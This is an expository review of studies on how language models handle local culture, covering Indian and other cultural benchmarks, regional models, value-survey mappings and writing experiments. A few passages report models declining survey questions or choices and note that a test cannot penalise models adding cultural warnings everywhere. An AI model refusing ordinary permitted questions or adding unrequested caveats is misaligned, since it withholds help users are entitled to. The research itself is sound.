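OpenAI used a stricter filter for IndQA, a test of Indian culture and everyday life with 2,278 questions in 12 languages. According to *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts, including journalists, linguists and a chess grandmaster, wrote difficult questions that require reasoning. They also listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid and assigned points to each item, which a model judge adds up. OpenAI then ran the questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed.

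The filter leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, independently of each other. If the test-maker drops every question the first model got right, the first scores zero on the remaining 500 and the second scores about 50%. The real distortion is smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions and OpenAI required several failures before keeping a question. Still, OpenAI warns that the filter could disadvantage its own models. It also advises against comparing scores across languages, since the questions differ.

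OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. Models give different answers on different runs, so a model that failed a question during filtering will sometimes pass it on a second try. This variation alone could account for some of the apparent progress since the models used for filtering. The news site Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40%. That score is a poor measure of how much GPT-5 knows about India, because the test leaves out most of what OpenAI's models could already answer.

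### Problems that the user doesn't mention

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran embedded tests in May 2026 for the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

They began with 20 sensitivities for each country. One for Turkey is that throwing bread away is disrespectful. Fifteen of the 20 cover five areas, with three in each: gifts and symbols, food, death and mourning, public conduct, and rank and forms of address. The other five are legal traps, such as restrictions on photography. A model with web search proposed candidates, and two native speakers per country ranked them.

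Each sensitivity has a short query from someone who is about to break the norm without realising it. In the Turkish case, a user might say they have stale loaves left after a party and ask which bin they go in. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote longer requests in which the same mistake is a minor detail of another task. The user might want a closing routine for a café, with staff hours and a cleaning budget, and mention that the day's leftover bread goes in the rubbish. Another model checked that each request was natural and the problem easy to miss. The native speakers chose the best five requests for each of the 20 sensitivities, making 100 per country.

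GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply recognised the problem. Ten leading models recognised it in an average of 83.2% of the short queries and 49.9% of the embedded requests, and every model did worse on the embedded requests.

| Model | Short query | Embedded request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
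| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |

Missing knowledge can't explain most of this drop, because a model that objects to throwing away the loaves when the query is about nothing else has learned the norm. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 differ by one point on the short queries and by 39 points on the embedded requests, so a buyer who ran only the short queries would have thought them equally good.

The drop still has more than one possible cause. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the embedded requests are longer and ask for something else, so a model working on a cleaning budget may recognize the problem with the bread but leave it out as not worth raising. The short queries are also not quite direct questions, since they don't ask whether a norm exists. Models might do better still if asked outright how Turks feel about throwing bread away, in which case the gap between knowledge and use is wider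 than 33 points. Because the problems in the requests had to be easy to miss, 49.9% is not an estimate of how often models notice such problems in ordinary use.

The scoring also has limits. The judge gave credit only when a reply explicitly recognised the sensitivity, so a model that silently changed the routine to send the bread to a farmer for animal feed might have scored nothing, even though it would have avoided the offence. Every request also contains a violation, so the test cannot penalise a model that adds cultural warnings to everything. The judge agreed well with native speakers, on 87.6% of 350 replies, but those replies came from seven countries that did not include Türkiye.

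### Differences between countries

Average recognition of the embedded problems was highest for the United States (69.5%), followed by South Korea (59.8%), Indonesia (52.9%), Germany (51.6%), Japan (51.5%), Spain (47.2%), France (46.1%), the United Arab Emirates (44.1%), Türkiye (38.5%) and India (37.7%).

The American lead is consistent with models defaulting to the dominant market. The rest of the order fits that explanation less well, since France and Spain score below Indonesia, but the lists may differ in difficulty. Choi and colleagues looked for norms that few outsiders know, and the 20 French norms and the 20 Indonesian ones may not be equally obscure. Each country's score also depends on only 20 norms, no matter how many requests the test-makers write for them.

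The test uses only one language per country, so a low score for India could come from weak Hindi. To check this, Choi and colleagues repeated the test in English for seven countries. The average score was 47.5% in both cases. English raised scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and lowered them slightly for Spain, France and Germany. Weak Hindi or Turkish is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 points with the United States. Comparing places that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, would separate the effect of country from that of language, but this has not yet been done.

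They also asked whether the results merely reflect general ability. Each of the ten models answered 500 Global MMLU questions in each of the ten languages. Across the 100 pairs of model and language, accuracy on this exam correlated at 0.84 with recognition of the embedded problems, so it seems a translated exam would do almost as well as the cultural test.

Much of that correlation, however, comes from averages. Strong models do well on both tests in every language, and every model tends to do well on both in English. Choi and colleagues subtracted each model's average and each language's average from the scores. The remainders measure, for example, how much better or worse GPT-5.4 does in Turkish than expected from its general strength and from how hard Turkish is for all the models. The correlation between the remainders on the two tests was only 0.23, so the shared variation fell from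 about 71% to about 5%.

Some of that fall is inevitable. Average exam accuracy ranges only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and each single score is uncertain by about three points either way. Once the averages are removed, much of what is left in the exam scores is noise, which weakens any correlation. An exam score therefore still helps someone choose between a strong model and a weak one, but it is little help in predicting where a given model will do unusually badly. Korean, for example, has the lowest exam average of the ten languages but the second-highest recognition of embedded problems.

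### Telling the model where the user is

If models know more about a society than they use, stating the country in the prompt is an obvious remedy. Veselovsky and colleagues, who gave the pumpkin example, tested how much this helps in April 2025 on seven models from 2024. Many of their questions offered a choice between an American and a local answer, such as George or Sergey as a common name "here". They compared prompts in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali that gave no location with English prompts that began "I live in" and named the country. Models usually did more than 10 percentage points better with the English prompt. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. In one family, the gap was 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

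This comparison changes the language as well as the context, so a model with poor Bengali would improve even if the country made no difference. A further experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the prompt in the local language and putting a single local word in front of it, such as the name of a dish, a city or the currency. The gap shrank sharply for every model and language. One word can't teach a model which names are common in Russia, so the model must already have had that knowledge. This is good evidence that models default to the dominant market, at least on questions this easy.

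When the prompt gave no location, GPT-4o refused to choose on 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. A test that requires an answer counts these refusals as failures, but asking where "here" is would be a sensible reply.

Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without the country stated. Stating the country made the stories more alike, though the change was too small to mean much for GPT-4o. A model judge also found these stories more stereotyped. The researchers had more success when they altered the model's internal activity directly. They calculated the average difference between its internal states with and without the cultural context, then added that difference while it wrote. The stories became local and stayed varied. This method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most users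 don't.

Naming the place doesn't always work either. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) collects 19,530 names, dishes, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs, some Asian and some Western, in nine Asian languages. It also includes sentences from social media that only a local item can complete, such as one about a drink the writer must try on a trip to Korea. Four open-weight models gave the Western item a higher probability than the Asian one in 30% to 40% of cases. A model with no grasp of the context would do so in about 50%.

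The test shows that the models favor whatever is common in their training text, even when the sentence names the country. The results don't mean that the models would recommend a Western drink to three or four of every ten visitors to Korea, because many items on the lists are rare. A model can give an obscure Korean drink a low probability because the word seldom appears in text, yet name a popular Korean drink if asked to finish the sentence itself. That may be why the location helped less here than it did with George and Sergey.

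The bias isn't specific to Asian languages. Naous and colleagues found that models often favoured Western names and items in Arabic too, using CAMeL, the 2024 benchmark that *Camellia* extends. The bias can also affect tasks that require no local knowledge. *Camellia* tested whether models could pick out Asian and Western names placed in the same paragraphs, and accuracy in several languages depended heavily on which culture the name came from.

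### Whether regional models do better

Several governments and companies have responded by building regional models, which are trained or adapted for one country or language area. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models with six general-purpose ones. Four of the Indian models were built from general-purpose models in the study, so comparing each with its starting model shows the effect of the added training. The table gives accuracy on 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs.

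| General-purpose model | Indian model built on it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra 7B | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata 7B | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta 8B | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M 24B | 81% | 79% |

Three of the four models got worse. Agarwal and colleagues mark all these changes as statistically significant, but that overstates the evidence. They asked each of the 46 questions 120 times with the options in different orders, which measures the score on those questions very precisely but adds no new questions. Sarvam-M's two-point loss amounts to about one question. It is safer to conclude that more training on Indian languages brought no clear gain in knowledge of India, and probably a loss in Gajendra's case.

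Asking the model to answer as an average person in India made little difference. The questions differ in kind from those of Veselovsky and colleagues, so the results don't necessarily conflict. One of the Indian questions was which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. That question already names the culture, so a reminder adds nothing, and a model that gets it wrong probably doesn't know the answer.

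Agarwal and colleagues tested Indian models on 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and none of the models leaned significantly toward the Indian answers. For example, more than half of the Indian respondents said military rule would be a very or somewhat good way to govern the country, while Sarvam-M assigned a 98% probability to "very bad". These results show that a model can learn Hindi without picking up the views of people who speak it. A mismatch with public opinion is not always a fault, however, and many people would be glad of Sarvam-M's answer.

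In another experiment, 115 Indian participants wrote short essays about a favourite festival, food and public figure, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or more exotic.

Regional models also did badly on embedded requests. Choi and colleagues tested 27 of them, three for each country except the United States. The best, South Korea's EXAONE with 236 billion parameters, recognised 30.0% of the problems, and most models recognised less than 15%. Many of the models are very small, and the 12 with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 1.1%, compared with 13.8% for the eight with more than 50 billion.

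Size and general ability don't fully explain the differences between models. A.X-K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on the Korean version of Global MMLU, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%, but it recognised only 7% of the embedded Korean problems, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. How regional models compare also depends on which general-purpose models they are compared with. Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, both large general-purpose models, recognised only 18% and 11% of the problems in Korean, fewer than EXAONE. Choi and colleagues report short-query results only for the ten leading models, so it isn't clear whether the regional models lack the knowledge or don't use it.

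There is weak evidence in favour of regional training. On the 84 French questions in *MSQA*, CroissantLLM, a small model trained mainly on French and English, got 11 right (13.1%), while a general-purpose model of the same size got three (3.6%). But a chat version of CroissantLLM couldn't follow long messages well enough to make use of local facts. It recognised none of the embedded French problems and gave a relevant reply to only a quarter of the requests.

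Combining general-purpose and regional models may work better. One team in the SemEval competition had a general-purpose model debate with models for the continent and the country. The system averaged 55.1%, lower than GPT-4.1 alone, but it beat GPT-4.1 by 14 points on both Irish and Singaporean Tamil, and by about five on Moroccan Arabic and Sri Lankan Tamil. The result doesn't show which part of the system helped, but the gains came in languages where GPT-4.1 was weak, which is where one would hope a regional model could help.

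### When the test is at fault

A low score on a cultural test isn't always the model's fault. NormAd-ETI is a widely used set of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, the model answers yes, no or neither to whether the behaviour is acceptable. It gets one of three levels of help: the relevant rule, the country and a general value, or the country alone. Scores fall as the help decreases, and people have taken this as a sign that models know little about local manners.

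*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) examines how the test-makers arrived at the answer "neither", which is correct for 797 of the stories. The test-makers paired each of these stories with a rule from an unrelated culture, so "neither" means that the rule doesn't apply. For example, a story in which a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving is paired with a rule to dress neatly and avoid old clothes. A model that sees this rule can tell that it has nothing to do with the story. If the model sees only the word "Peru", however, it has no rule to reject, so it will probably say that thanking the host is acceptable, which the test marks wrong.

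The effect on scores is large, even for the newest models in the audit. Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed every "neither" story but scored about 94% on the 1,818 stories whose correct answer is yes or no, calculated from the published figures. Its overall score of 65.3% would suggest that it misjudges a third of everyday situations. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.9% overall and, by the same calculation, about 80% on the yes-or-no stories.

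Singh and colleagues then asked the seven models in the audit whether the rule applies to the story and, separately, whether the behaviour is acceptable. They scored each question by adding the success rates on the two possible answers and subtracting 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the prompt gives | Original test, accuracy | Does the rule apply? | Is the behaviour acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
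| The rule | 78% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| The country and a general value | 61% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| The country only | 55% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

When the prompt gives only the country, the models score near chance on whether the rule applies, as would anyone who hadn't seen the rule. They still score well above chance on whether the behaviour is acceptable, although that score also falls, from 0.88 to 0.53. The original conclusion therefore has some basis, because models do judge manners less well when they have to supply the rule themselves, but the single score exaggerates the drop.

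Asking two questions didn't keep the answers separate in the five small models. Even when shown the rule, they marked it as not applicable an average of 38 points more often when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it, although the rule was equally relevant in both cases. The two larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed almost no such confusion.

Singh and colleagues propose that researchers report the two results separately, along with the size of this confusion. They want any successor to the test to define what each answer means, label explicitly whether a rule applies, and score acceptability only where one does. These changes are sensible and would take little effort. The audit covers one benchmark and has no human scores for comparison, so it doesn't show how common such faults are in other cultural tests.

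In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues used NormAd stories as one of four tests. All 12 models judged American etiquette more accurately than Indian etiquette, whichever kind of help they had, including a prompt that stated the rule. Some of that gap may come from the format, if the Indian and American stories contain different shares of "neither" answers. A model that has just read the rule doesn't need to know Indian manners to apply it, so something other than missing knowledge must be making the Indian stories harder. This test is therefore weaker evidence about what the models know than the questions about Indian customs.

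## What value surveys of models show

No treatment guideline settles what a nurse should say when a family wants to consult the grandmother before a child gets an injection. To find out whose values a model expresses in such cases, researchers mostly ask it questions from surveys of people and compare its answers with those of respondents in many countries.

### Placing models on a map of countries

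The usual yardstick is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Topics include the importance of God, trust in other people, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to relatives.

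In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions. Their prompts told the model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar, without naming a country. They averaged the results over ten such phrasings for every model except GPT-3, then placed the models among 107 countries and territories.

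On the cultural map, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models consistently favoured self-expression but differed on the traditional–secular axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4 Turbo more traditional.

A model and a country can share a position on the map and still disagree on several of the ten questions, because the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's individual answers. GPT-4o may therefore answer some questions differently from Finns, even though it is close to Finland on the map.

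Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance between its answers and the country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43. Naming the country did not help for 29% of countries.

### How much of a position is noise

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. The models included four from Chinese developers (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Yi model) and AceGPT, which had further training on Arabic text. Ten of the 12 gave enough answers to place on the map, and all ten, including the four Chinese models, fell in the self-expressive half. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT refused to answer the question on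 national pride.

But the ten positions are far apart, with GPT-4o-mini and the middle-sized Qwen model about seven units from each other. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the average position is close to the one in the earlier study, but scattered positions can average out to that point even if few of the models are near it. Their data are better evidence that the models share a lean toward self-expression than that they resemble any particular group of countries.

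They also measured how steady each answer was. Seed noise is how much a model's answer to a question varies when they run the same prompt ten times. Wording noise is how much it varies across 30 phrasings of the instructions, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They compared the two with how much the models differ from one another on that question, using standard deviations throughout:

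Noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) / spread between models

Suppose a model has seed noise of 0.4 and wording noise of 0.8 on a question where the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio of total noise to spread is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models, so by this test the answer is not reliable evidence of that model's cultural position.

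Of the 117 model-question pairs with a valid ratio, 49 (42%) failed. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on only two, though both came from the same company and were tested with the same procedure. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved the middle-sized Qwen model by only 0.1.

The failure count is probably too high. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the invented case, that gives 0.89 instead of 1.2, and the answer passes.

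The ratio also tests whether researchers can tell models apart, not whether the models as a group differ from a country. Suppose every model rates the acceptability of homosexuality at about 9 out of 10, with a spread of 0.5 and noise of 0.6. The ratio is again 1.2, so nobody could rank the models, but all of them would still be far from a country that averages 2. Something similar happened in the study, where four of the models always answered that question with a 10.

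The tone of the prompt affected the size of the models' lean more than its direction. On average, both friendly and combative prompts pushed models further toward self-expression and secular values. The variation between prompts is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that one model has Dutch values and another Swedish ones, but a weaker reason to doubt that models lean toward self-expression at all.

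### Training data or the survey itself

Tao and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the lean: the English prompts, the skewed training text and the values of a US-based development team. Nguyen and Ahmad think the survey matters at least as much as the training data. They point out that Qwen fell in the self-expressive half despite heavy training on Chinese text, and that an Arabic model had no position.

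An unreliable survey explains why models' positions change with the tone of the prompt and why some models are missing from the map, but random noise can't explain why ten models lean the same way. Shared training text could explain it, since Chinese developers also draw on the English-language web. So could a fault that affects every model equally, such as asking all the questions in English.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested the effect of language by giving four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They measured the distance between each answer and the spread of local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the model's answers to local people's than a plain English question did. Negative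 numbers mean the model's answers moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

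Switching to the local language made almost no difference relative to the starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37, so English wording is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-5.4 came much closer when it was asked to predict what a local person would say than when it was told only the user's country. Evidently it can predict some local opinions that it doesn't give as its own answers, which may be what a user wants.

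The best predictions removed only about a fifth of the distance, but no model could have removed all of it, because part of the distance measures disagreement among local people. If 62% of people choose one option, a model that picks that option is still 0.38 away from the full spread of answers.

The rating scale may also affect the results. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) replaced the survey questions with dilemmas that have two possible answers. In one, the model chooses whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, instead of rating how important religion is. The study measured the probability that each of three small models gave to each answer. All three leaned further toward secular and self-expression values than they had on the direct questions.

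If the rating scale had created the lean, the lean should have shrunk in the dilemmas. Refusals and cautious answers to the direct questions may instead have hidden part of it. One model gave a 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of its direct answers, and another refused up to 30% of the questions. But the dilemmas aren't pure measures of values either, since a devout member of a minority religion might well support elective holidays. When Dang and colleagues gave both the direct questions and the dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam, the direct answers significantly predicted the choices for only six of the ten values.

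Experimental evidence also indicates that training can make a model lean toward one group's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on survey answers from opposing American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions the training had covered, the models' answers became more one-sided than the training data. The preference also spread, more weakly, to questions the training had not covered. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

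Liu and colleagues then used the tuned models to generate training data for smaller ones. The smaller models picked up the preferences even though this data contained no explicit opinion questions. Preferences could spread this way from one company's models to another's, which might help explain why Chinese and American models resemble each other. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened, and its groups were all American, but it does make narrow human feedback a credible explanation alongside one-sided web text.

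The shared lean seems more likely to come from training than from the survey, because it persisted when one study changed the language and another changed the format. The survey still strongly affects how strong the lean looks and where any one model scores. None of these studies compared base and tuned versions of the same models across languages, so they can't separate the effect of web text from that of feedback.

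### When the format decides the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about which country a model resembles.

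Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o's choices produced a ranking when it had to favour one country's people over another's, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

They treat the ranking as a product of the forced choice. Dang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and think neutral answers conceal a model's real tendencies. Which format is more informative depends on the use. A model asked to rank lives in conversation can usually decline, so it seems fair to offer a neutral option in the survey. But a user who asks whether to take a job abroad or stay with ageing parents often wants a recommendation, and a model that always picks the midpoint of a scale may still favour one side when it gives advice.

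Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far. The comparison is harsh because the human figures are national averages, which are close together, while a model has to choose one of four options on each question. A real person from Japan would probably also be further from the Japanese average than that average is from Germany's, since most variation in values is within countries.

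Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such surveys register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results, which would make it harder to pick a format that gives the answer they want. They do not conclude that the surveys are worthless.

### Values in advice

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice instead of opinions. The models answered users from ten countries about ten dilemmas, including whether to leave a job because a husband expects it, accept a match arranged by the family or contradict a manager. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from these scores a score for each country, based on its answers to a related question in the World Values Survey.

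On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The table gives the results for four countries. Its advice scores are calculated from the published survey scores and gaps.

| Country | Survey score | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.85 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.68 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata reads this as Western-style advice for people who don't share Western values, with Japan as an exception because models rely on an outdated stereotype of it. The advice scores don't fit this reading neatly. The judges rated the advice to Indian users as balanced, and the gap for Germany was nearly as large as the gap for India. Advice to Japanese users was still on the individualist side, and it counts as too collectivist only because Japan's survey score is so high on individualism.

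Those survey scores are doubtful. Japan scores 5.00 on attitudes to divorce, which the paper describes as the end of the scale. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, so the scores probably reflect each country's standing relative to others. Subtracting such a score from a judge's rating of advice doesn't give a meaningful distance. The paper's text and table also give different scores for India on women's careers (2.08 and 1.00).

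Comparing only the advice scores avoids this problem. The models gave Nigerians advice almost as individualist as the advice they gave Germans, although people in the two countries answer the survey very differently. This is decent evidence that the models adapt too little to Nigeria, but the judges were also AI models, knew each user's country, and agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

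The models' lean also changed direction with the subject. Compared with the survey, the models were most individualist on women's careers and arranged marriage. They were slightly more deferential about contradicting a manager than expected from the survey scores.

It is less clear that the individualist advice was bad. The woman in the career dilemma writes that she doesn't want to give up her job. A good answer would consider how her neighbours' average opinion may affect what she can safely do, but that opinion doesn't determine what she should want. The study didn't survey anyone from the ten countries about whether the replies were useful.

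### Agreement within a society

Most of these comparisons reduce a country to an average, which hides how much its people agree. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, also measures that agreement. Suppose a researcher asks 100 villagers 20 questions about what to feed a sick child, and has no answer key. She first calculates how closely each pair of villagers agrees. If the villagers share a set of beliefs, a single underlying factor will account for much of the agreement. She then gives each villager a "competence" score for how closely their answers match the shared view, even though that view may be medically wrong. Finally, she averages everyone's answers, giving more weight to villagers with high scores, and treats the result as the village's view.

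*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the method to the World Values Survey in ten countries. For each country, ten models answered as a local person would, using six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers. The study calculated one consensus for the models and another for the human respondents. The table shows how often the two matched, and how much more of the agreement a single factor explained among models than among people. The ranges cover two groups of five countries, one ethnically diverse and one more uniform.

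| Subject | Matching answers | Difference in strength of consensus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80–100% | +17 to +18 |
| Corruption | 80–88% | +12 to +23 |
| Science and technology | 36–48% | +15 to +20 |
| Economic values | 28–32% | +8 to +14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36–44% | −31 to −3 |

On religion and corruption, the models gave the majority view but overstated how widely people share it. On science and economic values, the models agreed with one another more than people do, but mostly on an answer that differed from the majority view. On well-being, which includes questions about how often a family has gone without food or medicine, the models agreed with one another less than people did. A single score for cultural alignment would hide these differences.

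The design partly explains the excess agreement. Six answers from one model to similar prompts are bound to be more alike than answers from six strangers, and most prompts asked how "someone" from the country would reply, which encourages a typical answer. Still, a model that treats the majority view as unanimous could serve religious or political minorities badly. Models may also understate the differences between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales.

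### What stated values leave out

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday use. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their behaviour, but researchers cannot assume the same of models. Although the advice study comes closer to ordinary use, it also scores replies against national opinion rather than what the user needed.

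Stated values also have little to do with most of the ways a model can fail the nurse. A model could answer all ten questions as the average Nigerian does and still recommend the malaria drug that her clinic ran out of last week, while one that answers like the average Finn could begin by asking which drugs she has.

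## Studies of users and practitioners

In other studies, researchers ask users about a model's answers or observe what happens when people work with it. Few of these studies are large, and only some include a comparison group.

### A writing experiment in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a paid-study website. All had always lived in the country where they were born. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words at a time from GPT-4o. The others wrote without suggestions.

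Indians and Americans both wrote faster with suggestions. Indians averaged 180 seconds per piece with suggestions and 278 without, a saving of 35%, while Americans averaged 161 and 232, a saving of 30%. The difference between the two savings was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, because they wrote faster for each suggestion they accepted. This measure, words per second divided by the number of accepted suggestions, mixes the writer's own speed with the help received. Suppose each accepted suggestion saves ten seconds. One writer would need 200 seconds to write 60 words alone, accepts three suggestions and finishes in 170. Another would need 260 seconds for the same number of words, accepts five and finishes in 210. The first writer scores about twice as high, although each suggestion saved both writers the same amount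 of time.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians altered suggestions in more of their pieces than Americans did (63.5% compared with 59.4%), which might mean the suggestions suited them less. They tested the gap by resampling the data 100 times and treating the resamples as new observations, which can make almost any gap look significant. With 144 Indian pieces and 116 American ones, the standard error of the gap is about six points, so a four-point gap is very weak evidence.

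The evidence that suggestions changed what Indians wrote is better. The researchers scored pairs of texts on how similar they were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Indian and American texts on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple program that guessed the writer's nationality was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. On the leave emails, which seldom mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy was 82.9% without suggestions and 60.0% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions.

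The content changed too. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who had help wrote about family gatherings, happiness and warmth. Another unaided participant described a Malabar biryani recipe with nutmeg, served with date chutney, while an aided one praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The first celebrity GPT-4o suggested was never the one the Indian participant wrote about, and all but one of these first suggestions were Western. It is less clear that the help changed what people chose to write about. Three aided Indian pieces named sushi as the favourite food and no unaided one did, but the share about Christmas was similar (five of 36, compared with three of 24).

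The experiment assigned suggestions at random, so it is good evidence that they caused these changes. It is weaker evidence that a Western model in particular was the cause. Pieces also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect may be a generic machine style. GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the text in the aided Indian pieces and 42% in the American ones, which would change Indian writing more even if the style were neutral. A fair test needs a second model with Indian defaults. *Fluent but Foreign* later included an Indian model, which had a similar effect.

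The prompt gave GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country, so the results show its default behaviour, not how much stating the country would help. The Indian participants were unusual, since 85% had a degree and all did paid work on an English-language website. The researchers did not ask writers or readers which version they preferred.

### Danish speakers judge the answers

In *DAKULTUR* (2025), Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot let 63 people write their own requests over two months. The requests called for knowledge of Danish culture, such as what to bring to a Danish beach or whether a cyclist may turn left at a traffic light. The participants accepted or rejected answers from three models, making 1,038 judgments in total.

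All three models were versions of Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model from Meta, and all were instruction-tuned on examples translated into Danish. Only SnakModel had first been trained on text originally written in Danish. The table compares the users' verdicts with scores on two automatic tests.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Translated question answering | Danish citizenship test | Answers users accepted |
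|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with translated instructions | 64.4 | 58.5 | 13.9% |
| Chat model with translated instructions | 62.5 | 55.6 | 15.0% |
| SnakModel | 64.7 | 71.9 | 42.4% |

The three models score nearly the same on the translated test, but SnakModel is well ahead on the native one, as it was with users. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but the example shows how a developer who tracked only the translated score could have missed a threefold improvement. Users rejected answers because the facts were wrong or incomplete, and almost never because the Danish was bad.

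Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute the result to the native data. That is plausible, but SnakModel also had more training in total, and there was no version trained on an equal amount of translated text to compare it with. The result contrasts with the Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign*, two of which started from the same Llama 2 7B and scored lower on Indian customs after further training. The tests and the training both differed, so the safest conclusion is that local training can help a great deal but doesn't do so reliably.

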